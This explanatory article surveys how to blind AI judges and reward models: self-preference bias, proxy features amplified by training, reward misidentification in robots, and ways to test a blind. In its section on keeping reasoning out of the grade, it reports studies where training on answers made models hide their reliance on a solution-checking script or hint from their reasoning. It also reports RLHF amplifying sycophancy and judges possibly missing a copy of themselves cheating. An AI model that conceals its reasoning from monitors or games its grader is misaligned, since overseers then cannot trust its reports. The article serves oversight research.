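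Yang, Hu and colleagues also had the most biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Steering the judge

Activation steering aims to correct a judge's self-preference by adding a direction to its activations, whereas linear erasure removes one. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B, which chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. Three other AI models voted on which summary was better, so the researchers could separate the judge's mistaken votes for its own summaries from its justified ones.

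One method finds a direction to add to the judge's activations by taking their average over unbiased verdicts and subtracting their average over biased ones. The other adjusts the direction step by step until the judge gives the desired verdicts. A comparison method fine-tunes the judge on examples of good verdicts. "Labels shown" means the judge was told which summary was its own.

| Method | Mistaken votes for itself corrected | Correct votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for the rival overturned |
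|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaging, labels hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Step-by-step, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Step-by-step, labels hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the steering methods corrected 97% of the biased votes, but the averaging method did so largely by making the judge vote against itself. It overturned nearly all the votes the judge had correctly given itself. The step-by-step method with hidden labels overturned about half of the correct votes, whether or not the judge had voted for itself. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but overturned far fewer correct ones. Reminding the judge about self-preference corrected none of the biased votes.

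Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that deserved and undeserved self-preference may involve different directions, or may not be linear at all. The experiment covers one small judge and one task, so a better direction may exist. But a judge that could reliably distinguish its deserved votes from its undeserved ones could already identify the better answer, so it would hardly need steering.

### Using a different judge

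Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model not judge comparisons that include its own answers. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, and neither answer can truthfully be labeled "your own". The judge also no longer automatically makes the same mistakes as a model it is judging.

A judge from the same family as the model being judged is a poor substitute for an unrelated judge. In the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failing code from GPT-OSS 120B, which is in its family, as from unrelated models, and GPT-OSS 120B was about 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's. Some of this may be because strong models' errors are hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that judges favour models trained on text the judges produced, so two models with different names may still be related closely enough to bias the judging.

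Pombal and colleagues also tested a panel of five judges from different families, deciding by majority vote. The panel, which included GPT-5, reduced the bias towards GPT-5's code from a ratio of about 20 to about 4. Part of the remaining bias comes from mistakes that the judges share, and adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers showed this using tests that every model's program had failed, where the right verdict is always "fail", so any agreement beyond chance has to come from shared errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.15 on code and 0.31 on instruction-following.

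Replacing the judge may also mean using a less capable one. Mahbub and Feng found that DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall, but less accurately when its own answer was wrong, so the better choice depends on whose work is being checked. They warn that a model monitoring a copy of itself for cheating may miss it. For code, developers can avoid much of the problem by running the tests, because the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

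## Training a model against a blinded grader

Redaction may shrink a judge's bias to a fraction of a point, but training a policy on the judge's scores repeatedly rewards whatever bias remains, so even a small bias can greatly change what the policy writes.

### How far a leak can grow

In the earlier example, raters added half a point to every answer by a favoured model, and a scorer learned from their labels without seeing the models' names. Suppose a new policy starts by imitating the favoured model in half of its answers and the other model in the rest, and both kinds of answer are equally good. Developers then train the policy using the scorer's output as the reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point.

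Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when this kind of training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) makes a model more likely to endorse users' mistakes. They use a standard formula for the policy that the training would reach if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is how often the starting policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores. In this idealised form, training only makes existing answers more or less common according to their scores, and adds no new ones. With $\beta = 10$, each answer's weight is $\exp(10r)$. If one answer scores 0.1 points more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their frequencies by 2.7. A lead of 0.5 points multiplies it by 148.

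If the scorer can see which model each answer imitates, the favoured model's share rises from 50% to 99%. If that information is deleted but the stock phrase is left in, the share still rises to 89%. The phrase appears in 90% of the favoured model's answers and 10% of the other's. Answers with the phrase score 0.4 points higher, so they get 55 times as much weight, and most of them imitate the favoured model.

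| What the scorer can use | Raters' bias left in the scores | Answers imitating the favoured model after training |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 100% | 99% |
| One clue that is right 90% of the time | 64% | 89% |
| One clue that is right 60% of the time | 4% | 55% |
| Fifty-one independent 60% clues | 78% | 95% |

With the 90% clue, redaction removes 36% of the bias from the scores but prevents only about a fifth of the rise in the feature. A single weak clue does little harm even after training. More training pressure wouldn't make it much worse, because the policy can at most put the clue in every answer, and only 60% of answers with the clue imitate the favoured model. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 increases the share of answers that imitate the favoured model from 55% to just under 60%. With fifty-one weak clues, that share can approach 100%, because an answer that contains all of them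 almost certainly imitates the favoured model.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that have the feature, $m_1$ the average weight of those answers, $m_0$ the average weight of the rest and $Z$ the average over all answers. Training changes the feature's share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The feature therefore spreads exactly when the answers that have it carry more weight on average. When training pushes gently (small $\beta$), this depends on whether those answers score higher on average. When it pushes hard, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose the grader takes 0.05 points off 99 in every 100 answers with the feature and adds 1 point to the other one. The feature then lowers the average score slightly, and with $\beta = 1$ its share falls from 50% to 49%. With $\beta = 10$, the rare high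 scores outweigh the rest and its share rises from 50% to above 99%, even though the grader has no average bias towards it.

Developers can get the same effect without training by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If all the answers were equally good, keeping the highest-scoring of four from the example policy would give an answer in the favoured model's manner 85% of the time.

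Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled answers from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the claim that a bias in the scores predicts which way the answers will move, but the experiment involved no redaction, so it doesn't measure how much information gets past a blind.

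### When training spreads the proxy instead

The percentages in the table are based on the assumption that training preserves the link between the proxy and the feature. In the example, nine in ten answers with the stock phrase imitate the favoured model before training, and the formula preserves that proportion because it treats all equally good answers with the phrase alike. A real policy is a neural network and may learn a simpler rule, that the phrase raises the score of any answer.

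Once every answer contains the phrase, they all get the same bonus and the scorer no longer rewards imitation of the favoured model. That model's share could then stay at 50%. If its answers were 0.1 points worse for some other reason, its share would fall to 27%. The designer would have succeeded in stopping favouritism towards one author, but every answer would now contain a stock phrase that doesn't improve it.

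If the feature is initially rare, the proxy can also spread much further than the feature while the link between them holds. Suppose the policy starts out imitating the favoured model in only 1% of its answers. Training with the name visible raises that to 60%. Training with only the phrase visible raises it to 7%, but raises the share of answers containing the phrase from 11% to 87%. Nearly all the answers with the phrase are in the other model's style, because that style is much more common.

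The spread of "Yes, you are right." in Wang and colleagues' experiment looks like a language model adopting a proxy, though their starting model already tended to use the phrase.

A designer can stop the feature from spreading by subtracting points from every answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps the feature at its starting share:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

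If answers with the feature carry less weight than the rest, no penalty is needed. In the example with the 90% phrase, a penalty of about 0.2 points brings the favoured model's share back to 50%, but about 93% of the answers still contain the phrase, so the designer would have to penalise that separately. Applying the penalty requires detecting the feature in each new answer during training. This is easier with a record of the feature, which is a reason to keep the feature and neutralise it rather than delete it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make mistakes, and that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

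### Deleting distractors from robots' rewards

Robotics researchers met this problem early, in systems simple enough that they could identify which input caused it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They generated the preferences from a known reward function, so they could compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

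| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models were accurate on new comparisons but still produced poor policies. The reaching arm folded up and spun. Its joint speeds were irrelevant to the goal, but high speed correlated very slightly with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then spun faster than any arm in that data and received a learned reward of 45, compared with 3.4 for the policy that reached the target. Joint speed has no ceiling like the one in the stock-phrase example, where an answer either contains the phrase or doesn't.

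Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs irrelevant to the goal, which they call distractors. This helped the reaching arm greatly, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed. In most of the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and even behind the head. Removing distractors didn't fix the scratching task either, but the reward model did much better with an extra input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

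Deleting an input that matters can be worse than leaving distractors in. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included information about the food and 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the reward model gave too much weight to the spoon's position and to joint movements that had no bearing on success. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the reward model's missing input caused the failures.

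Those experiments used small networks and simulated robots, but later work has found the same weakness. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer a robot that picks up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training. On new comparisons with the same colours, the reward model chose correctly 98% of the time, but its accuracy was only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours.

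The researchers attached a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", instead of deleting colour. Their method splits the reward model's representation of an episode into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the preference with the first part. They also added a second task in which the larger cube was always blue. With the colours swapped, the model was 82% accurate on the original task, compared with 60% for a model that learned both tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the preferences came with a reason. Reasons provide information that preferences alone don't, but the reasons in this experiment were generated automatically and always right, and human raters may give vague or mistaken ones.

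Designers are often unsure which inputs matter, and then deletion is risky. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to hand over a mug of coffee from demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model read each instruction and listed which of 19 inputs were relevant. The researchers compared two ways to use the list:

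- setting the irrelevant inputs to zero
- keeping them, but adding random noise to each during training and penalising the reward model if its output changed

Deletion and the noise method both worked better than the instruction alone when the list was correct. When the list came from the language model and contained errors, deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the noise method still worked well. A reward model can recover from a mistaken penalty if the demonstrations show that an input matters, but it can't use a deleted input.

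### Keeping the reasoning out of the grade

Hiding a model's reasoning from its grader can fail to keep that reasoning candid, even if the grader never sees it or infers anything about it.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure feedback spillover. Training on the answer also changes the reasoning, in two ways. First, the same network writes both, so if it loses reward for using a certain word in its answers, it may become less likely to use the word anywhere. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. If reasoning that avoids the word tends to lead to answers that avoid it, that reasoning earns more reward, and training reinforces it.

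Some invented numbers illustrate the second route. Suppose a model mentions a word in its reasoning half the time. Its answer omits the word 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions it, and 90% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. If training eliminates every answer that contains the word, the share of reasoning without the word rises from 50% to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) is 0.6. The answer is a proxy for the reasoning here, as the stock phrase was a proxy for the author.

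A simple training update makes the second route explicit. Let $r_{\text{task}}$ be the reward for solving the problem and $r_{\text{pen}}$ the penalty for something in the answer. Let $g_R$ be the change to the network's weights that makes the reasoning more likely, and $g_A$ the change that makes the answer more likely given that reasoning. Ordinary training changes the weights in proportion to

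$$(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})(g_R + g_A)$$

Multiplied out, this contains the term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_R$, which adjusts the reasoning because of something the grader saw in the answer.

The researchers propose a repair for each route. The first uses one model to write the reasoning and a separate model to write the answer, so habits that the answer model learns can't carry over through shared weights. The second drops the term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_R$, so the penalty applies only to the words of the answer, while the reward for solving the problem still applies to both the reasoning and the answer. Each repair leaves the other route open. For example, with two models and an ordinary update, the reasoning model still gets more reward when its reasoning leads to answers that the grader scores highly.

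Drori and colleagues tested this on three tasks, using open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and averaging results over ten runs. In each task, the reward combined a score for the right result with a penalty for mentioning one particular thing in the answer.

| Task | What the answer lost reward for | Effect on the reasoning | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved at a computer terminal | Mentioning the script that checks solutions | Mentioned it less often | Spillover gone, reward still high |
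| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Writing out the expanded derivative | Expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it came back at the same reward |
| Questions that come with a hint | Mentioning the hint | Mentioned it much less often | Mentions came back, but reward fell almost to zero |

In the first and third tasks, the model still relied on the script or the hint, so its reasoning had become a less complete account of how it got the result. The researchers saw spillover in every setting they tried.

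The problem occurs more reliably than the repairs fix it. According to the paper's abstract, the repairs improve both candour and performance compared with ordinary training, but this holds only for the first two tasks. On the questions with hints, either repair alone kept the reasoning candid but lowered the reward somewhat, and when both were used, the model hardly learned the task. Separate models also cost more to run. In an early experiment by the same team, training with two models took about 30% longer, though a smaller model could probably write the answers.

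The model also didn't need the remarks that disappeared, such as a comment about where it had found the solution. The experiments therefore don't show that reasoning would disappear if the model needed to write it down to solve the problem.

Redaction can also fail through technical errors. Anthropic found that one such error let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, with an uncertain effect on how the model reasons. Such accidents may matter less than ordinary training on answers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes a guess that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because of indirect pressure from training. The suggested reason is that Anthropic's models don't sharply separate reasoning from answering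 and sometimes think in the answer, where the grader can see it. If that is right, spillover from training on answers already affects the reasoning of large commercial models, and fixing the technical errors would leave most of it in place.

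## How to test whether a blind holds

A designer can read the redacted files to confirm that a feature is gone from the overseer's input. It is harder to find out whether the feature still affects the verdict. Five tests can help, but they measure different things, so a blind can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Procedure | What a pass shows | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Train a classifier to predict the hidden feature from the remaining input | This classifier can't find the feature | A better classifier, or the overseer, might find it |
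| Paired edits | Change the feature, leave everything else alone and compare the scores | The score doesn't respond to that edit | Bias through proxies that the edit left in place |
| Matched gaps | Compare verdicts on equally good cases with and without the feature | The feature makes no average difference at equal quality | Biases that cancel out, and errors in measuring quality |
| Blind then reveal | Record a verdict, reveal the feature, then record another | Learning the feature doesn't change the verdict | The overseer may already have inferred the feature |
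| Guessing | Ask the overseer what the designer hid | The overseer can't say, or doesn't | Influences that the overseer doesn't report |

All five tests examine the overseer, so none can detect feedback spillover, which changes a model's reasoning even when nothing leaks to the grader. To detect spillover, developers have to compare the model's reasoning before and after training.

### Recovering the feature

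For a recovery test, the tester trains a classifier on some of the redacted cases and measures its AUC on the rest. The classifier should receive exactly the same input as the overseer, as in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, and should be at least as capable as the overseer. For an AI judge, that means fine-tuning a strong language model, because a program that counts words will miss clues that the judge can use.

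A low AUC shows only that the classifier being tested could not reliably recover the hidden feature. In the race-blind charging pilot, a simple classifier recovered more from the redacted files than a human annotator did. A small neural network could still recover attributes that LEACE had hidden from a linear classifier.

One way to check the classifier is to plant a leak. Ceccon and colleagues added an artificial input to their datasets, made from the protected attribute plus random noise, and varied the noise to make the leak stronger or weaker. Their recoverability measure detected the leak. A designer could insert a harmless phrase into 60% of one author's answers and 40% of another's. If the classifier misses this planted clue, its failure to find others is little evidence that the blind holds.

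The test also needs enough answers. With 100 test answers, half from each author, a classifier guessing at random will usually score between about 0.39 and 0.61, so a score near 0.5 can't rule out a weak leak. With 2,000 answers, the range narrows to about 0.47 to 0.53.

If the AUC is high, the designer can't rely on redaction alone and has to test the verdicts. As the chest X-ray models showed, a high AUC doesn't prove that the overseer is biased.

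### Editing the feature and nothing else

Paired edits test the overseer's verdicts directly. The tester can swap a label without changing the text, but changing a feature like length or tone requires rewriting the answer, and a language model doing the rewriting tends to change other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that a rewrite meant to change one feature can mislead by changing another. They tested whether a reward model's scores depended on whether a film review began with a vowel, which they had no reason to do. They put typos only in the reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it no longer began with a vowel. The reward model was reacting to the typos, but someone comparing only the scores would attribute the two-point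 rise to the change of opening.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changes the feature, then changes it back, and the tester compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the original. The review with its vowel restored also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be answer $y$ rewritten so that the feature has the value $w$, and let $R$ be the score. For an answer that starts with the feature, the estimate is

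$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

If an answer starts without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Averaging the score differences over many answers gives the effect of the feature. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, their two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while a single rewrite and a plain comparison of average scores both suggested a growing penalty for vowels.

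They prove that the method works under two assumptions:

- The rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit.
- Those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature.

The first assumption can easily fail. A rewriter may add headings when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The two rewritten versions would then differ in headings as well as length, and any effect of the headings would look like an effect of length. Authorship is even harder to test, because if GPT-4o rewrites both versions, both may sound like GPT-4o, and the test could miss a judge's preference for that style.

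Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on several leading reward models than a comparison of averages suggests. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from faulty measurement. Their finding applies to the reward models they tested and doesn't overturn the experiments in which AI judges preferred artificially lengthened answers. They also found that a reward model designed to correct length bias had improved less than it seemed and may have begun to penalise complexity.

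The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60, though somebody still has to read a sample of the rewrites to judge whether they changed the right thing. Reber and colleagues also point out that knowing how sensitive a reward model is to a feature isn't enough to predict exactly how a policy trained on its scores will behave.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

A matched-gap test uses real cases and edits nothing. The tester groups cases by quality, then compares the verdicts on those with and without the feature. If the verdict is approval or rejection, the gap among good cases is

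$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{feature, good}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{no feature, good})$$

This is the gap in true positives that Ceccon and colleagues measured. Researchers use the term "equal opportunity" when the gap is zero. It covers only good cases, so the tester should also measure the gap for bad ones. A judge may treat two authors' good work identically and still be more lenient with one author's mistakes, as GPT-5 was with its own failing code.

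Matched gaps can reveal a leak that paired edits miss. In the earlier example, raters favour one model's answers by half a point, and a scorer trained without the model's name picks up the bias through a stock phrase. Suppose the tester has 100 answers from each model, and an independent measure rates all 200 at 7 out of 10.

| | Score | Favoured model's answers | Other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
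| With the phrase | 7.45 | 90 | 10 |
| Without the phrase | 7.05 | 10 | 90 |
| Average score | | 7.41 | 7.09 |

In the paired-edit test, the tester swaps the author's name in each file, redacts the file again and has the scorer regrade it. The redacted text is unchanged, so every score is too, and the blind passes. It fails the matched-gap test, which finds a difference of 0.32 points between equally good answers.

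A broader edit would rewrite each answer in the other model's style, including the phrase. That comes closer to testing counterfactual invariance, which covers the author's name and everything else the author affects. If the rewriter used the phrase as often as the model it was imitating, this edit would also reveal a gap of 0.32. But it works only if the rewriter reproduces the habits that matter, whereas the matched-gap test works even if nobody has noticed the phrase.

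The matched-gap test depends on a good measure of quality, and using the raters' own scores as that measure gives a badly wrong result. The raters gave the favoured model half a point extra, so when two answers have the same rating, the favoured model's answer is half a point worse. The scorer reproduces only 0.32 points of that bonus, so it scores the favoured model's answers 0.18 points lower than others with the same rating and looks biased against the model it favours.

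Random errors in measuring quality can also make a fair judge look biased. Suppose one model's answers are a point better on average, and a fifth of the variation in measured quality within each model's answers is noise. When two answers have the same measured quality, the better model's answer is truly better by about 0.2 points on average, so a fair judge would appear to favour that model. For code, running the tests gives a fairly reliable measure of quality. For essays, the best measure may be a panel of raters with no reason to share the judge's suspected bias.

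Small samples are another problem. In the German credit data, Ceccon and colleagues found an average gap of 0.07 between older and younger applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across training runs. If a judge approves about half of all good answers, a test needs roughly 1,600 good answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in approval rates.

### Revealing the feature afterwards

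In a blind-then-reveal test, the overseer gives a verdict on the redacted material, then sees the hidden feature and gives another. California's race-blind charging has this form, except that the second review also brings in new evidence. A cleaner test reveals only the feature. It should also include some cases in which the overseer reconsiders without new information, because people and models sometimes change their verdicts anyway.

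This test is easy to misread because it measures only the bias that the blind stopped. Suppose an AI judge has the same biases as the scorer in the example. The favoured model's answers have an advantage of 0.32 points before the judge learns the names and the full 0.5 points afterwards. The reveal adds only 0.18 points, and the 0.32 points that got past the blind don't show up in that change.

A large change means that the feature affects the judge's decisions and that the blind was preventing at least some of the harm. No change can mean that the author's identity doesn't affect the judge's decisions, or that the judge had already inferred it. A recovery test can help separate these explanations, since the judge is unlikely to have inferred an identity that the strongest available classifier can't.

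People also tend to stand by a verdict they have just given, which makes the change look smaller. With an AI judge, the tester can avoid this by starting a new conversation for the second verdict.

### Asking the judge to guess

Drug trials have long used a simpler test, which is to ask patients or doctors which treatment they think the patient received. Most trials still don't do this, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. When they do, a common way to score the answers is Bang's blinding index. For patients who received treatment A, it is

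$$\mathrm{BI}_A = P(\text{guess } A \mid A) - P(\text{guess } B \mid A)$$

People who answer "don't know" count toward the total but not as right or wrong guesses. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if there are as many right guesses as wrong ones. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, say that a blind is conventionally considered successful if the index is within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 by a looser standard. They call these cut-offs ad hoc.

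A blind can fail because the treatment's effects reveal who received it. Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, gave 35 depressed patients either psilocybin, a psychedelic, or the vitamin niacin in identical capsules. None of the patients had taken psychedelics before, but those on psilocybin rated the intensity of their experience at 7.1 out of 10 on average, against 1.2 for niacin. A year later, 16 of 17 patients in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly guessed which they had received. If the remaining patient guessed wrongly, the indices are 0.88 for the psilocybin group and 1 for the niacin group.

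The doctors who rated the patients' depression also guessed well. On day 8 they were right about 12 of 17 psilocybin patients and 15 of 17 niacin patients, which gives indices of about 0.41 and 0.76 if their other guesses were wrong. By then, depression scores had fallen 7.3 points more with psilocybin than with niacin. Yngwe and colleagues acknowledge that unblinding may have affected the size of that difference.

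The blind held much better in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, where cardiologists reviewed heart measurements without knowing whether an AI or a human technician had made them. They guessed correctly in 32% of cases, wrongly in 24%, and were unsure in 43%. The index was below 0.09 for both groups, well within the usual limit. The blind still leaked a little. When the cardiologists guessed, they were right 57% of the time over nearly 2,000 guesses, which is too often to be luck.

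The index can mislead when read for only one group. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, which gives that group an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham version also guessed that theirs was real, so patients could barely tell the two apart. An AI judge that labels every text it rates highly as its own would produce the same pattern.

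A correct guess may also come from legitimate evidence. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, two-thirds of the placebo patients guessed correctly and a fifth guessed wrongly, which gives a blinding index of 0.46. Of the 26 who were right, 20 said they hadn't improved, and eight of those 20 also said they had few or no side effects. Similarly, a judge may guess that a stronger model wrote an answer because the answer is good, and it should give that answer a high score.

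A judge that wrongly thinks it wrote an answer may favour that answer, so the tester should group the judge's verdicts by what it guessed, as well as by the truth, and compare the groups. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* (Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine in which 62% of the adolescents guessed their treatment correctly after six weeks. By week 12, those who had guessed fluoxetine had improved by 27 points and those who had guessed placebo by 17, while the difference between the actual treatments was under 3 points. The patients who improved most were those on placebo who had guessed fluoxetine. Some may have guessed fluoxetine because they already felt better, so the guess may not have caused the improvement.

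With an AI judge, the tester should ask for the guess in a separate prompt, so that the question doesn't influence the verdict. A judge's failure to guess is weak evidence that the blind works. In the example, the judge could answer "don't know" every time and still give higher scores to answers with the stock phrase. Mahbub and Feng's results for Mistral also suggest that what a judge says it recognizes is a poor guide to its bias.

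### Someone has to keep the record

All of these tests need a record of the hidden feature. Without it, a tester can't train a classifier, sort answers into groups or check the guesses. A designer who wants to hide a feature from the overseer should therefore delete it from the overseer's input but keep a copy elsewhere.

Someone separate from the overseer has to keep the record of what was hidden. In the psilocybin trial, only the statistician could see which patient had received which drug until the study ended. An AI developer can do the same by giving each answer a random number and storing the authors' names in a file that the overseer can't open.

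The tests don't require access to the overseer's internal activations, so a customer can run them on a closed AI judge by submitting cases and reading the verdicts. But outsiders usually can't submit cases to a reward model that a company uses only for its own training, so they would have to rely on the company's results or get permission to test it.

If the overseer judges people, the hidden feature may be sensitive personal data, and keeping a record of it carries legal risk. Guessing the feature is a poor substitute for recording it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) predicted race from surnames in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, and found that true disparities above 0.10 could appear as small as 0.02.

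EU law now lets more organisations process real sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The permission previously covered providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that harmful bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, or arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

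Under *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, an organisation may use special categories of personal data only if this is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessary" (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), but the Council and Parliament raised it.

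Several of the conditions affect the choice of test:

- **Other data must not be good enough.** An organisation has to explain why synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. Invented résumés are often enough for paired edits, but they can't show how a system treats its real applicants, which is what a matched-gap test measures.
- **Other parties must not receive or access the data.** This could make outside audits difficult. An auditor might have to send the organisation a test to run and receive only the totals.
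- **The organisation must delete the data** once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A developer that retrains its overseer a year later may have to collect the data again to repeat the test.

The organisation also has to restrict and document access to the data. Article 4a's extended permission creates no duty to look for bias. None of these restrictions applies to records of an answer's length or of which model wrote it, because those records contain no sensitive personal data.
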